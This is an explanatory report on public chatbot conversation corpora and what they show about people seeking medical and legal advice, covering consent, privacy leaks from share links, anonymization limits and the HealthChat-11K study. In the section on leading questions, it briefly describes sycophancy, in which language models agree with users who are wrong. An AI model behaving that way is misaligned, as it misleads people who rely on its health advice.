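# Public chat corpora as evidence about medical and legal advice from AI

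## What is a public chat corpus, and what does it record?

A public chat corpus is a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots that outside researchers can obtain. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply to whatever a user types. Since 2023, university groups, a nonprofit institute and a French ministry have released several corpora, the largest of which holds millions of conversations. Many of these conversations are about code, stories or homework, but some are about a rash, a prescription or a landlord.

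Researchers often test an LLM's medical or legal knowledge with exam benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These benchmarks measure what a model knows when the question includes every relevant fact, but patients and tenants often leave facts out. Surveys get closer to actual use, but they record what people say they ask, and people sometimes forget or are too embarrassed to say.

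Companies keep most chatbot conversations on their own servers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, attribute the companies' reluctance to release them to competition and the proprietary nature of the data. Companies occasionally publish a developer-internal analysis, a study of their own users' conversations that gives aggregate results without the conversations. For example, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used Microsoft's access to follow about 12,000 users of the Bing Copilot chatbot. Microsoft's data cannot leave the company, so they ran the same analysis on a public corpus and released the code and labels for that part. Outsiders can therefore check the public-corpus results but not the Copilot results.

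Public corpora fill part of this gap. Some makers ran a free chatbot and kept the logs. Others built shared-link corpora by collecting conversations that users had made public through a chatbot's share function.

### Corpora from free chatbots

To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets. One passed messages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4. Nobody needed an account, though users had to agree to data collection before they could type. From April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024 the chatbots logged 2,713,695 turns, a turn being one user message and the reply to it. The server stored turns rather than whole conversations, so the team had to stitch them together by matching each turn's earlier history, IP address and browser details. That gave 1,054,528 conversations.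 The team kept back 14,743 for a benchmark and released 1,039,785. (One passage of the paper has 1,009,245 instead, but the subtraction supports the larger number.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of these conversations and GPT-4 about 24%, but the mix changes a lot over the year. The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so all conversations from those months are with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model. From January 2024, GPT-4 answered more conversations than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

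WildChat-4.8M continues the same collection to July 31, 2025. The 4.8 million conversations in its name include toxic ones. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) describe a version without them, which has 3,199,860 conversations. The oldest model in that version is GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newest is GPT-4.1 mini. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that this version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of the rest. That share looks too high for the whole release. After removing duplicates, the same paper finds that 758,979 conversations, about a quarter of the total, are identical to ones in the first WildChat, which predates both models. The 90% probably describes the newer conversations.

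The 3.2 million conversations in WildChat-4.8M also represent far fewer than 3.2 million people with a question. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations are templated, meaning that their first 500 characters are shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, which accounts for 200,698 conversations, instructs the model to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof suspect that somebody running an online bot had found free access to GPT. Most of this traffic arrives after September 2024, so anyone who counts medical or legal topics in the later months has to decide first how to handle the bots.

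Collection may not be over. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) mentions that a free GPT-5 chatbot is now available too.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where a research group let visitors try competing models. Visitors could chat with a single model, pick two and compare them side by side, or send a message to two anonymous models that the site chose at random. The site was free, required no registration, and obtained consent through its terms of use. The corpus holds one million conversations from April to August 2023, in 154 languages, from 210,479 IP addresses.

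Twenty-five models answered users in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but some answered far more often than others. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from the group that ran the site, was the default and answered in 490,712 conversations. Alpaca-13B, also small and open, answered in 62,469. GPT-3.5 Turbo has 7,578 conversations, GPT-4 has 7,304 and Anthropic's Claude 2 has 2,241. A study of the answers is therefore mostly a study of models that few people would have gone to for advice even in 2023. Zheng and colleagues argue that the users' messages are valuable on their own, because other models can answer them. Sending recorded user messages to a newer model to see how it answers is called replay.

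The French government runs a similar comparison site, compar:IA, and publishes the results. *compar:IA* (2026) lists three datasets: the conversations, visitors' votes for one answer or the other, and their reactions to single messages. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) counts 641,277 rows, one per turn, and at least 119 models in the July 2026 release.

Users' votes partly reflect how an answer appears on the screen, which makes them an imperfect measure of good advice. From March 2026, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer all at once or let a fresh one unfold gradually. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incorrect.

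### Corpora from shared links

In December 2022, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web link (*New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, 2022). Researchers then collected the shared pages, but there is no single ShareGPT corpus with a fixed size. LMSYS's *Vicuna* describes a set of about 70,000 conversations, while the copy that Zhao and colleagues compare with WildChat has 94,145, with 92% of its turns in English. LMSYS used its set to train Vicuna, so nearly half the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations.

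ShareChat applies the idea to five commercial chatbots. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for web addresses in the format that each company uses for shared conversations. They then opened every page in an automated browser and saved what it showed. They got 142,808 conversations and 660,293 turns, from April 2023 to October 2025:

- 102,740 from ChatGPT
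- 17,305 from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search
- 14,415 from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI
- 7,402 from Google's Gemini
- 946 from Claude

The release that researchers now download can be smaller. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in a language-filtered version from August 2026.

ShareChat keeps parts of the page that the free-chatbot corpora lack. Its Perplexity and Grok conversations include the sources the chatbot cited, which are useful for checking a drug dose or a statute. Some Grok and Claude pages also include the model's visible reasoning. But the fields depend on what each company displays. Only ChatGPT and Grok pages give a time for each turn, and Perplexity and Claude pages do not name the model version.

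*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat and adds new conversations every week. On September 9, 2026, it had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, including 114,198 from ChatGPT and 80,297 from Grok. ShareChat's list supplied 31% of the links, and the rest came from web archives, code repositories, and posts on sites such as Reddit and Bluesky. It is by far the most current of these corpora, with 104,778 conversations dated 2026. Some of those may be older, because the maintainers use the day they saved the page when they have no date for the conversation.

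The maintainers also keep toxic material that other corpora omit. They label it by LLM annotation, in which a language model assigns the labels and people usually check a small sample, but no people checked these labels. The models flagged 14,998 conversations as harmful, most often for misinformation.

| Corpus | How conversations got in | Dates | Size | What answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Two free chatbots on Hugging Face | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) |
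| WildChat-4.8M | The same service, continued | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 conversations without the toxic ones | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site for trying and comparing models | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | 25 models, Vicuna-13B in 49% |
| compar:IA | French government comparison site | Release of July 2026 | 641,277 turns | At least 119 models |
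| ShareGPT | Links from a browser extension | From December 2022 | About 70,000 or 94,145 conversations, depending on the copy | ChatGPT |
| ShareChat | Share links found through web archives | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude |
| sharetrawl | Share links from archives, code and social sites | To September 2026, updated weekly | 244,484 conversations | Nine platforms, ChatGPT and Grok in 80% |

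### One record, field by field

WildChat has the most detailed records about the user, so an invented example in its format shows what researchers have to work with. A user writes, "I have an ear infection and half a pack of amoxicillin from last year. Will that clear it up?" The chatbot advises against using leftover antibiotics and suggests seeing a doctor, and the conversation ends. The record gives the date as March 14, 2024, the model as a January 2024 version of GPT-4, the country as the United States and the state as Ohio. It also has a long string of letters and digits in place of the IP address, and moderation results that are all negative.

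Most studies rely on the text field. A researcher can tell from it that this message is guidance seeking, meaning a request for personal or practical help with one's own situation, and not a student's question about how antibiotics work. It is also a leading question, one that proposes its own answer. The text shows what the user left out, such as whether the patient is an adult or a child, and whether a doctor diagnosed the infection or the user is guessing. Zhao and colleagues noticed that real users are often inexplicit in this way and need more than one turn to get what they want. Their software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before release.

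A researcher can use a conversation's date to count questions by month, or to compare an answer with the medical guidance or law in force that day. beSpacific's *1 million ChatGPT conversations* notes that the time in a WildChat record marks the end of the conversation. According to Zheng and colleagues, each LMSYS-Chat-1M record has an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and moderation results. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also lists a flag for redacted personal information. From these fields, a researcher can't tell which country a conversation came from, or when it took place within the five months of collection.

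The model field lets a researcher compare how different models handled similar questions. Researchers need the field because asking a chatbot which model it is is unreliable. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that hosts WildChat, explains that GPT-4 sometimes identifies itself as GPT-3 in these logs. It identified its version correctly on ChatGPT's own website, possibly because OpenAI adds hidden instructions there. WildChat's chatbots called the models directly, so a reply in the corpus may differ from what a ChatGPT customer would have seen that day, even from the same model.

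The string in place of the IP address is a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address. A researcher can use it to check whether the person with the ear infection came back a week later, but the answer will usually be no or unknowable. People's addresses change, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, and an office or a household can share one. After filtering out addresses that looked shared, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashes in WildChat-4.8M, or about 1.4 conversations per hash.

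Country and state also come from the IP address, through a commercial lookup table. They add little to the ear infection example but may be essential for a question about eviction, because the right answer depends on where the user lives and users don't always mention it. The lookup will give the wrong location for someone who is travelling or using a VPN. The shared-link corpora have no location field, so researchers have to guess the jurisdiction from the text.

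Moderation results come from software that scores messages for categories such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. They can help a researcher find conversations where a user may be in danger, but they are imprecise. Zhao and colleagues ran two such tools on the first WildChat. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. This imprecision matters more for WildChat-4.8M, because its standard release leaves out conversations judged toxic. The filter has quite possibly removed some frank questions about sexual health or suicidal thoughts along with the pornography.

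### What no record contains

No record contains the user's identity. Age, sex, income and medical history appear only if the user typed them, and nobody has checked them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that WildChat's users are anonymous and their demographics are unclear. The person with the amoxicillin could be a parent, a nurse or someone testing whether the chatbot would give a bad answer.

The log also ends before the outcome. It doesn't show whether the ear infection got better, or whether the user followed the advice, took the pills anyway, or asked a pharmacist an hour later.

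Users sometimes end a conversation because the chatbot is slow, so its end does not show that they had what they needed. Chen and colleagues studied 4,378,514 WildChat replies and found that users were less likely to continue when congestion at the provider had delayed the answer. To learn more, a researcher would have to ask the user, but WildChat's makers never collected names or contact addresses.

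## What did the people in these corpora agree to?

WildChat's users gave permission twice for their conversations to be published. Visitors to the LMSYS site accepted its terms of use. The people in the shared-link corpora turned a conversation into a web page for their own reasons, and nobody asked them about research.

Zhao and colleagues report that WildChat users first saw a notice that the team might collect their messages, the model's replies, and technical details about their device and connection. The team could use this data for research, service improvement and product development, pass it to third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. To reach the chatbot, users then had to click OK in a pop-up to confirm the sentence "I agree that my data may be published or shared."

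That consent is about as clear as a free website can get, but users gave it before they had typed anything. For example, someone who clicked OK to get help with a cover letter may have asked about a lump an hour later.

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues describe no separate question about publication, and many people accept terms of use unread.

Consent is harder to classify in shared-link corpora. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) describes ShareGPT as conversations that users opted to share, but also criticizes it for collecting data without users' consent. Both descriptions are fair, because users chose to create a link without agreeing to be in a dataset.

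### What people expect a share link to do

People can create a link to a chat without wanting it to be public. A woman might do so to let her sister read a chat about their father's diagnosis. Yan and colleagues nonetheless defend ShareChat by arguing that users who create a link "establish a clear intent for public visibility", which is surely true of some users, such as people who post a funny answer on Reddit.

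In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT let users make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. The magazine Fast Company then found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear". OpenAI removed the option at the end of July, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that people had too many opportunities to "accidentally share things they didn't intend to". These users had to opt in, and Fortune (2025) notes that a disclaimer mentioned search results, but some users apparently missed or misunderstood it.

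Fortune put the number of conversations at over 4,500, but a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. That set included confidential contracts and people's questions about their relationships.

OpenAI had many pages removed from Google's search results, but copies survived elsewhere. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) covered the story on August 11. The archive held over 130,000 conversations when Claude, Grok and other chatbots were included, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186*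 (2025), many had been there since at least June 2024.

The archive may since have removed its copies of the chats. The newsletter *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* describes downloading over 10,000 of them, then getting an error for every page a few days later. It concludes that the archive had removed all the chats. But the error code, 403, only means that the server refused the request, so the archive may instead have blocked the download script.

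Claude users had a similar surprise in July 2026, when people on Reddit noticed that a certain Google search brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). By July 27, the conversations no longer came up in Google, although many still opened for anyone who had the link. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that apps and documents made with Claude still came up in the search engine.

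Anthropic told Nolan that outsiders could not guess or find a link unless the user had shared it. But TechSpot pointed out that the wording in the sharing window referred only to "anyone with the link" and included no clear warning about search engines. Anthropic had given the same explanation in September 2025, when about 600 Claude conversations appeared on Google and Bing. Tech2 reported that at least one affected user had told Forbes they had not posted the link anywhere.

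ShareChat searched the same archive for the same kind of web address. The newsletter writer's list had 101,464 pages, slightly fewer than the number of ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat. The two sets probably overlap heavily. If so, many people in ShareChat are people whom journalists described as exposed.

For many conversations, *sharetrawl* records where its maintainers found the link, which can help show whether the user published the conversation deliberately or by accident. A link in a Reddit thread is better evidence that the user wanted others to read the conversation than a link in the logs of a web-scanning service. It isn't proof, since someone else may have posted the link.

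### Why removing names is not enough

WildChat and ShareChat removed personal details in ten languages with the same two tools. One is named entity recognition, a model that marks words that look like names of people, places or organizations. The other is a set of rules that finds details with a fixed form, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. Zheng and colleagues instead tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal details, and left the text of the others unchanged.

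WildChat's hashed IP addresses create a further risk because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, researchers could combine them with browser details to link one person's conversations. Someone who mentions an employer in one conversation and a diagnosis in another is then easier to identify than from either conversation alone. The team nevertheless considers it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual.

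Mireshghallah and colleagues took 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, at most one per hashed IP address, and ran a commercial detector for personal information on the already cleaned text. It still found some kind of personal detail in over 70% of the queries, including a real passport number. The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes the names of organizations and fictional characters, and WildChat contains many stories.

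Their second result matters more for medicine and law. They had GPT-4 label the same conversations by topic, and almost 15% touched on something sensitive that a detector of names and numbers isn't built to find. GPT-4 labelled 4.1% of the sample as healthcare. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another was lonely while their parents divorced. The team checked 20 conversations for each label and found 87% of the labels correct on average. That check measures how often GPT-4 applied a label wrongly, but not how many sensitive conversations it missed.

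Medical and legal questions are difficult to anonymize because the facts that matter for the answer often identify the person. An invented example is "My mother was the school nurse in our village until her stroke in March, and now my brother has got her to change her will." The message contains no name, number or address for anonymization software to remove, but anyone from the village would know the family. If the dispute went to court, a stranger might be able to match the message to a public record.

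People ask chatbots about their children's symptoms, their ex-husbands' custody claims and their tenants' unpaid rent. Even WildChat's two-step procedure doesn't get consent from the people being discussed. Some users also paste in other people's documents. Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in 48% of translation requests, where the user might well be translating a letter or a certificate.

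### Chatbot Confessions

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what people reveal in shared conversations. In August 2025 the researchers gathered 123,961 share links from web archives and search engines. They managed to download 102,627 conversations and analyzed 100,342, of which 87,035 were from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot.

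The researchers first discarded the chatbots' replies, which might contain made-up examples of personal data. Then they replaced email addresses, phone numbers and other recognizable identifiers with coded placeholders. Finally, they used a language model on their own computer to search the users' messages for 44 types of private information, from bank accounts to mental health. The model also rated each disclosure by how sensitive it was, how directly it identified someone, and whether the user had given the actual information or only referred to it.

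The model found 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8% of the total. It rated 76% of the disclosures as low risk, 21% as high and 3% as critical. Location was the most common category, with 3,485 disclosures, followed by profile details such as names, jobs and family. About 7% of the ChatGPT conversations contained a disclosure, compared with 10% of the Gemini ones and 37% of the Copilot ones, so the pooled 8% mostly reflects ChatGPT.

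Only 327 disclosures concerned health. That would be about one in 300 conversations, but it doesn't measure how many health questions people asked, because a question about a drug's side effects is a disclosure only if the user connects it to a person. The study is even less informative about law, because its legal category includes only case numbers. A detailed account of an eviction would count only if it included other personal information, such as an address.

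Three privacy experts checked the model on 200 conversations, and it matched their majority verdict on 77.5% of them. The experts found disclosures in half of the 200, but the sample deliberately over-represented these rare conversations, so that share is not an estimate for the whole collection. The model flagged location about twice as often as the experts did, often because a user had merely named a city. It missed many profile details, such as a job or an employer. It flagged 21 health cases, close to the experts' average of about 22. The experts also found disclosures in 31 of the 117 conversations where the model had found none, so the 8% figure is probably too low.

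This 8% differs from the 70% in WildChat mostly because the two studies used different definitions. Mireshghallah and colleagues counted nearly anything that looked like a name or an identifier, while Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for private information about real people and told their model to ignore public figures.

Disclosures were more common in long conversations. Of the 2,036 conversations that the team had to split up for the model, 20% contained at least one disclosure, and 60% of the disclosures in these came in the final quarter of the user's messages. Users may grow more trusting as they go on. Mollaeefar and colleagues also allow that the task itself may require specific details late in the conversation, which seems at least as likely for somebody working through a symptom or a contract. The calculation may also exaggerate the pattern, because it divides a message's position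 by the number of messages, so a disclosure in a conversation with only one very long message could be counted in the final quarter.

### Ethics review, access and deletion

Yan and colleagues had approval from an institutional review board, the committee that reviews a university's research on people. Lawyers at Ai2 review each WildChat release. These reviewers can catch careless handling of data, but they can't give permission on behalf of users who never gave it.

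Mollaeefar and colleagues set stricter limits. They kept the conversations on their own machines and read only the 200 in the check. They withheld the details of their collection method so that nobody could copy it, promised not to publish any conversation, even redacted, and planned to delete everything after publication. They took the public backlash of 2025 as a sign that many users had not understood what sharing meant. Yan and colleagues used much the same kind of page but decided to release the text.

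*sharetrawl*'s maintainers approve each request for access by hand. They warn applicants that the conversations contain personal information, and their own labels flag 2,253 of the conversations for privacy harms. Applicants must promise not to identify anyone, redistribute the files, or infer sensitive personal data about the people in them. A strict reading of the last promise could rule out a study that labels which users have an illness.

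A person who wants a conversation removed from *sharetrawl* has to post its web address in a public discussion on the dataset's page. The maintainers then drop the conversation from the next weekly release and erase the earlier versions. Researchers who already have a copy must delete the conversation when the maintainers notify them. This process only helps people who know that the dataset exists, and anyone who reads the request can find the conversation. WildChat's users had no accounts, so a user who wants a conversation removed would struggle to show which one is theirs.

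Google can stop listing a page in its search results but can't take it off the web, as MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* explains. In the Claude episode, people had already archived and circulated copies, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### Health data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data about an identifiable person's health unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and WildChat's pop-up is the closest any of these corpora comes to it. Another exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public", which is the obvious defence for a shared-link corpus.

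The EU's Court of Justice read that second exception narrowly in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Users must have made an informed choice to make the data available to an unlimited number of people, so sending a link to a sister doesn't qualify. The exception also can't cover what a user reveals about another person's illness, because only the patient can make that data public in this sense.

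Researchers may have a separate route, since the GDPR lets EU or national law permit scientific research on health data with suitable safeguards, so what is lawful may differ between countries. Information about most legal problems has no comparable protection, although the GDPR does restrict the use of data about criminal convictions and offences. The GDPR does not apply to data that no longer identify anyone, so whether it covers a corpus depends largely on whether personal details were successfully removed.

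### Is a click enough?

The main argument for releasing conversations is that outsiders can then check what researchers and companies say about them. Mireshghallah and colleagues were able to download WildChat and show that it still contained personal details, which they reported to its makers before publishing. Nobody will be able to check *Chatbot Confessions* in this way once its data are gone. Mollaeefar and colleagues accept that their safeguards make the findings harder to verify. If every team adopted these safeguards, the public would have to take all such percentages on trust, including those about bad medical advice.

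Researchers and the public benefit from these corpora, but the users bear the risk. A leaked diagnosis or immigration problem can lead to someone losing a job or a home, and that person agreed with a single click, perhaps in exchange for free use of GPT-4. Better consent could also make the data less natural, because people may write differently when they know that strangers may read their words. Yan and colleagues present users' lack of this awareness as an advantage of ShareChat, but the advantage exists only because nobody told the users about the research.

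WildChat's procedure seems good enough for studies that count and compare conversations, although it leaves third parties unprotected. The case for treating text as confidential is much stronger for shared links, whatever the text's technical status. Quoting them is particularly risky because a distinctive sentence can lead a reader to the original page if a search engine still lists it. Mireshghallah and colleagues altered names and other details in their printed examples, and researchers who quote a medical or legal story from any of these corpora would do well to change more than the names.

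## What do people ask chatbots about health?

People mostly ask chatbots about treatments and about habits such as diet and exercise, and more than half send only one message. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, found this in HealthChat-11K, a set of about 11,000 health conversations that they drew from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversations contain about 25,000 user messages, which average 24 tokens, or somewhat under 20 words.

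In the current release, 6,780 of the conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 4,185 from WildChat. Most of the users were therefore on a site for trying out and comparing models, in the spring and summer of 2023.

### From two million conversations to 11,000

The team narrowed the two corpora down in six steps:

1. They used the corpora's own labels to drop conversations that were toxic or not in English.
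2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the rest, 20 conversations at a time. Its task was to remove sexual content, fiction, academic work and anything unrelated to health. About 37,000 conversations remained.
3. Gemini applied a second, stricter prompt with worked examples. It kept a conversation only if more than half of the user's messages described a health problem, asked for health information or reacted to the chatbot's advice. That left about 16,000.
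4. The team removed about 400 conversations by hand, and about 100 more that a text-similarity model scored as very close to examples they had already rejected.
5. They removed about 2,000 duplicates.
6. After labelling every message, they dropped conversations in which more than half of the user's messages were out of scope. The earlier numbers imply that this removed about 2,500.

The first step, which keeps only English conversations, removes more than half of WildChat. *WildClaims* (2025) counts 478,498 English conversations in the dataset. The toxicity filter may also have removed some frank questions about sex or suicidal thoughts, as it may have in WildChat-4.8M.

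The second step is hard to reconstruct. The prompt in the paper's appendix has categories for homework, quizzes and non-medical science, but none for fiction or for everyday subjects such as travel. A model that followed it literally would probably have kept far more than 37,000 conversations. Either the examples supplied with the prompt led the model to exclude many conversations that the categories don't cover, or the paper leaves out a step.

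One author, who has a background in public health, classified 300 conversations independently and agreed with 85% of Gemini's decisions to include a conversation (a precision of 0.85). If that rate held for the final set, about 1,650 of the 11,000 conversations would not belong there, although the later steps probably removed some of them.

Precision doesn't measure how many genuine health conversations Gemini discarded. The team preferred to include doubtful cases, but the paper doesn't estimate recall, the share of genuine health conversations that the filter kept. HealthChat-11K contains about 0.9% of WildChat's English conversations, well below the 4.1% healthcare share in Mireshghallah and colleagues' sample. Much of this gap is deliberate, because HealthChat-11K leaves out homework and duplicates. Still, the gap is large enough to make the dataset unsuitable for estimating how common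 health questions are, and it is better suited to studying how people ask them.

### A code for every message

Two clinicians helped the team build a taxonomy with two levels. Each conversation gets one of 21 specialties, such as cardiology or dentistry. Each user message gets one or more of 32 codes, in four groups:

- A, giving context (7 codes)
- B, asking for information or advice (16 codes)
- C, reacting to the chatbot or managing the conversation (6 codes)
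- D, out of scope (3 codes)

A question such as "What is a vasectomy?" needs only one code, B2, for information on tests and procedures. The invented message about leftover antibiotics is harder to code: "I have an ear infection and half a pack of amoxicillin from last year. Will that clear it up?" The ear infection is the user's principal concern, A1.1. The amoxicillin could be A2.3, current medications, or A2.4, other relevant context, since the user isn't taking it yet. The question could reasonably be coded as B5.1.1 (how well a treatment works), B5.2 (requests for treatment guidance), or both. The choice affects the results because the study looks for leading questions only among messages coded B5.2.

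Gemini assigned all the codes. A human annotator found a precision of 0.84, but only at the level of B5, without distinguishing B5.1 from B5.2. A second expert checked ten examples of every code and specialty and found at least eight correct each time. With eight of ten correct, a code's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Neither check measured how often Gemini missed a code that applied, so some codes may be more common than they appear.

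### What users wanted

The largest specialties are general health, mental health, and diet and nutrition. General health is large partly because the labelling rules put every general-knowledge question there, whatever the disease. For example, a question about the symptoms of leukaemia is counted under general health, not oncology.

Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of message. After one request, the user's next message was another request 57% of the time. The main exception was mental health, where users often described what was troubling them. Users with questions about children or the heart also did this, to a lesser extent.

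About a tenth of the dataset falls under "other" health requests. The team read 100 of these and found questions about vaccines and masks, the use of AI in medicine, population trends, and whether certain treatments are legal in particular countries. Many of these requests probably don't seek guidance. Even for ordinary medical questions, the B codes don't separate guidance seeking from general interest. For example, "What are the side effects of sertraline?" gets the same code whether the person asking has just started taking it or is curious after reading a novel about depression.

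Fifty-five percent of the conversations have one turn, 18% have two, 9% have three and 18% have four or more. Many people on these two services asked isolated factual queries, although *Testing the Black Box* (2026) argues that patients do not approach chatbots this way. Still, one-turn conversations account for only about a quarter of all user messages, so a researcher who samples messages at random will mostly see parts of longer exchanges.

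Users rarely showed what they thought of the answer. Thanks or another positive reaction appears in 1.23% of conversations, and disagreement, distress or another negative reaction in 1.99%. Conversations usually ended soon after either kind of reaction, but users who disagreed were about as likely to disagree again as to leave. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that some were trying to correct a mistake, while others may have been pushing the chatbot towards the answer they wanted.

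### Facts that arrive late

Patients often don't know which facts matter. Paruchuri and colleagues used their codes to find conversations in which a user asked for a diagnosis or treatment and only later gave more symptoms or medical history. One user asked how to lower a lab value, then mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Others asked for recommendations and later revealed that a clinician had already ruled them out.

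The paper describes this pattern through examples and gives no rate. Any rate would be a minimum, because 55% of the conversations have no second message that could reveal a missing fact. The person with the ear infection may have a penicillin allergy, which would make amoxicillin dangerous, and never mention it, but a doctor would ask about allergies. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) concludes from earlier research that chatbots may not usually converse the way human experts do.

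An experiment at Google gives some idea of how much the missing facts matter. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,257 questions from web searches, patients' calls to their care teams, and templates of chatbot conversations, which carry codes that match HealthChat's taxonomy. They paired each question with a real, anonymized health record that plausibly fit it. Gemini 3.0 Flash then answered each question three times: without the record, with a short summary of the patient's demographics, conditions and medications, and with full clinical notes.

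Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Average helpfulness rose from 0.13 without the record to 0.53 with the short summary. It was no higher with the full notes, which averaged over 10,000 words, at 0.49. Most of the benefit came from a few lines that many patients could have typed themselves. One question was what a fast heart rate means. A general explanation would satisfy many people, but this patient's record showed that the problem was persistent and that she was also losing weight and chronically tired.

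The test may exaggerate the effect, because the clinicians could see the whole record and would have noticed everything a general answer left out. They did not find the answers generated without a record significantly less safe or accurate.

### Leading questions

Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A question that already names a treatment encourages this. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests medical sycophancy in 1.2 million trials and distinguishes a false claim in the user's first question from one that the user raises after a correct answer. The false claims in these trials are part of the test design, whereas HealthChat-11K contains suggestions that users made unprompted.

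Paruchuri and colleagues used Gemini to look for leading questions among the messages that asked for treatment guidance. Gemini marked about 23% of these messages as leading. About 33% of the conversations with at least one request for treatment guidance contained a leading question.

The definition Gemini applied is also broader than the everyday one. A message counted if it asked about a specific treatment the chatbot hadn't mentioned in its previous reply. "Should I try a magnesium supplement for this pain instead?" proposes an answer. But the definition also covers a user who opens with "My doctor prescribed amoxicillin. Should I take it with food?" and one who returns to a drug the chatbot brought up two replies earlier.

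The count also misses some leading questions. In *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, Spivey gives the example of a user who states a diagnosis and asks what to do next. If the diagnosis is wrong, that question could do as much harm as one about the wrong drug, but the count excludes it because it names no treatment. The count would also exclude the question about leftover amoxicillin if Gemini coded it only as a question about whether the drug works.

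An annotator reviewed 100 messages and found 88% of the labels correct. It is unclear from the paper whether the 100 included messages that Gemini had marked as not leading. If they did, the true share of leading questions could be anywhere from 11% to 35%, depending on whether Gemini marked too many or too few. If all 100 had been marked as leading, then about 20% of the requests for treatment guidance were correctly marked as leading, and the number Gemini missed is unknown.

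Many leading questions are harmless, because the treatment the user has in mind may be the right one. To find out how many were not, two clinicians independently judged 75 leading questions, from which the team had already removed Gemini's false positives. One clinician considered 26 of them inappropriate and the other 28, with 18 in common. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Second clinician: inappropriate | Second clinician: acceptable | Total |
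|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: inappropriate | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| First clinician: acceptable | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Total | 28 | 47 | 75 |

The clinicians agreed on 57 of the 75 messages, or 76%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Given how often each clinician answered "inappropriate", they would have agreed on about 54% of the messages even if they had judged at random:

(26/75 × 28/75) + (49/75 × 47/75) ≈ 0.54

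Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges get beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

(0.76 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.48

By the usual conventions, this is moderate agreement. The paper's figure of 24% counts only the 18 messages that both clinicians considered inappropriate, so it is the lowest of several defensible figures. Each clinician objected to more than a third of the messages, and 48% of the messages drew an objection from at least one of them. With only 75 messages in the sample, the true share that both would consider inappropriate could be anywhere from about 16% to 35% because of sampling error alone.

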